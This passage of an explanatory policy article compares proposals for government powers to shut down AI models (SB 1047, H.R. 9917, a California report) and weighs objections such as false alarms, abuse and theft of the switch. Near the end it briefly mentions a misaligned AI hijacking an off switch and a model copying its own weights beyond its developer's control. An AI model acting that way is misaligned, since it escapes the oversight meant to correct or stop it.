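| SB 1047 | Training and all copies the developer controls | Mainly the developer | No separate test, but yearly outside audits | Vetoed in 2024 |
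| H.R. 9917 | Running copies and users' access | The developer or the secretary of homeland security | No | Introduced in July 2026 |
| California's report | Training, agents and access | The developer, or the state in an emergency | Yes, with independent checks | Recommendations only |

California's recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom announced on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation, which he wanted lawmakers to pass before he left office. By 2 December this looked unlikely. In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature, said lawmakers would meet for about two hours on 7 December and then adjourn until 4 January. Newsom's successor, Xavier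 Becerra, takes office that day.

CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that, according to Newsom, four lawmakers have drafted bills based on the recommendations. He planned an executive order to let state agencies start preparing for laws that have not yet passed. Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law, but the final text could differ greatly from the report.

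Even a bill passed early in 2027 might not take effect until January 2028, according to Wiblin. Lawmakers could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote, or they could pass it by a simple majority in a special session. CalMatters says a law passed in a special session would take effect immediately, but Wiblin says it would take effect about three months after the session ends, which matches California's constitution.

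The federal bill will have to be reintroduced unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Wiblin thinks Congress doesn't yet have the votes to override a presidential veto of rules like California's.

### Objections to a government shutdown power

A common worry is that officials will stop a model that isn't dangerous. Suppose they watch 20 leading models, and on any given day each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something harmless that looks like an emergency. They will see about seven false alarms a year. If a real emergency occurs once in ten years, they will see more than 70 false alarms for each real emergency. A shutdown could also do harm if hospitals or electricity companies depend on the model.

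Both American proposals try to limit the damage a shutdown could do. Under the federal bill, the secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to prepare milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or switching customers to an earlier version. California's report proposes that officials use the least restrictive measure that removes the danger, and lift the order once the danger has passed. These limits are sensible, but they slow the decision. Officials who wait for compelling evidence will make fewer mistakes but will sometimes act too late, as the dates from July suggest.

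A government could also misuse the power, for instance to punish a company that had criticised it. Under the federal bill, a company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary then has five days to answer. If the secretary doesn't answer, the request fails. The order stays in force throughout, so a company could be shut down for a week before the department that issued the order responds. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

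California's version would also take effect immediately, but a developer could ask a court to suspend the order while the case continued. The right to ask is a better safeguard against abuse, though a judge could mistakenly allow a dangerous model to restart. Companies might also challenge the law itself. Wiblin thinks they would most likely argue that it violates free speech, that California is regulating activity outside its borders, or that the shutdown power denies them a fair process.

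An attacker might also take over the switch, which would be an attractive target if it could stop every leading model at once. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists research questions about an international off switch, including how to protect it from human hackers and from a misaligned AI system that might use it to shut down other AI activities. Petrie's scheme of shared signatures would help, but, as described earlier, enough keyholders can always stop the chips by refusing to sign.

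Newsom's argument against SB 1047 applies to the federal bill too. Its threshold is also $100 million of computing power, so it would not cover a cheaper model that was just as dangerous. A lower threshold would cover more models but would burden small companies, which the bill directs the secretary to consider.

The hardest objection to answer is that some copies are beyond anyone's reach. If a developer publishes a model's weights, people around the world can download them, and an order to the developer doesn't affect those copies. The same is true of stolen weights, or of weights a model has copied to a server outside the developer's control. According to Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are difficult to disable.

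*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks how widely models can spread before an off switch becomes infeasible. One of its examples is a model so capable that the world could not implement an off switch if someone released it openly and it spread. The most important decision about such a model comes before release, while the developer still holds every copy and can delete them all. Once other people have copies, shutting the model down requires either finding their computers and persuading or forcing those people to stop running it, or having chips like Petrie's already in the computers.
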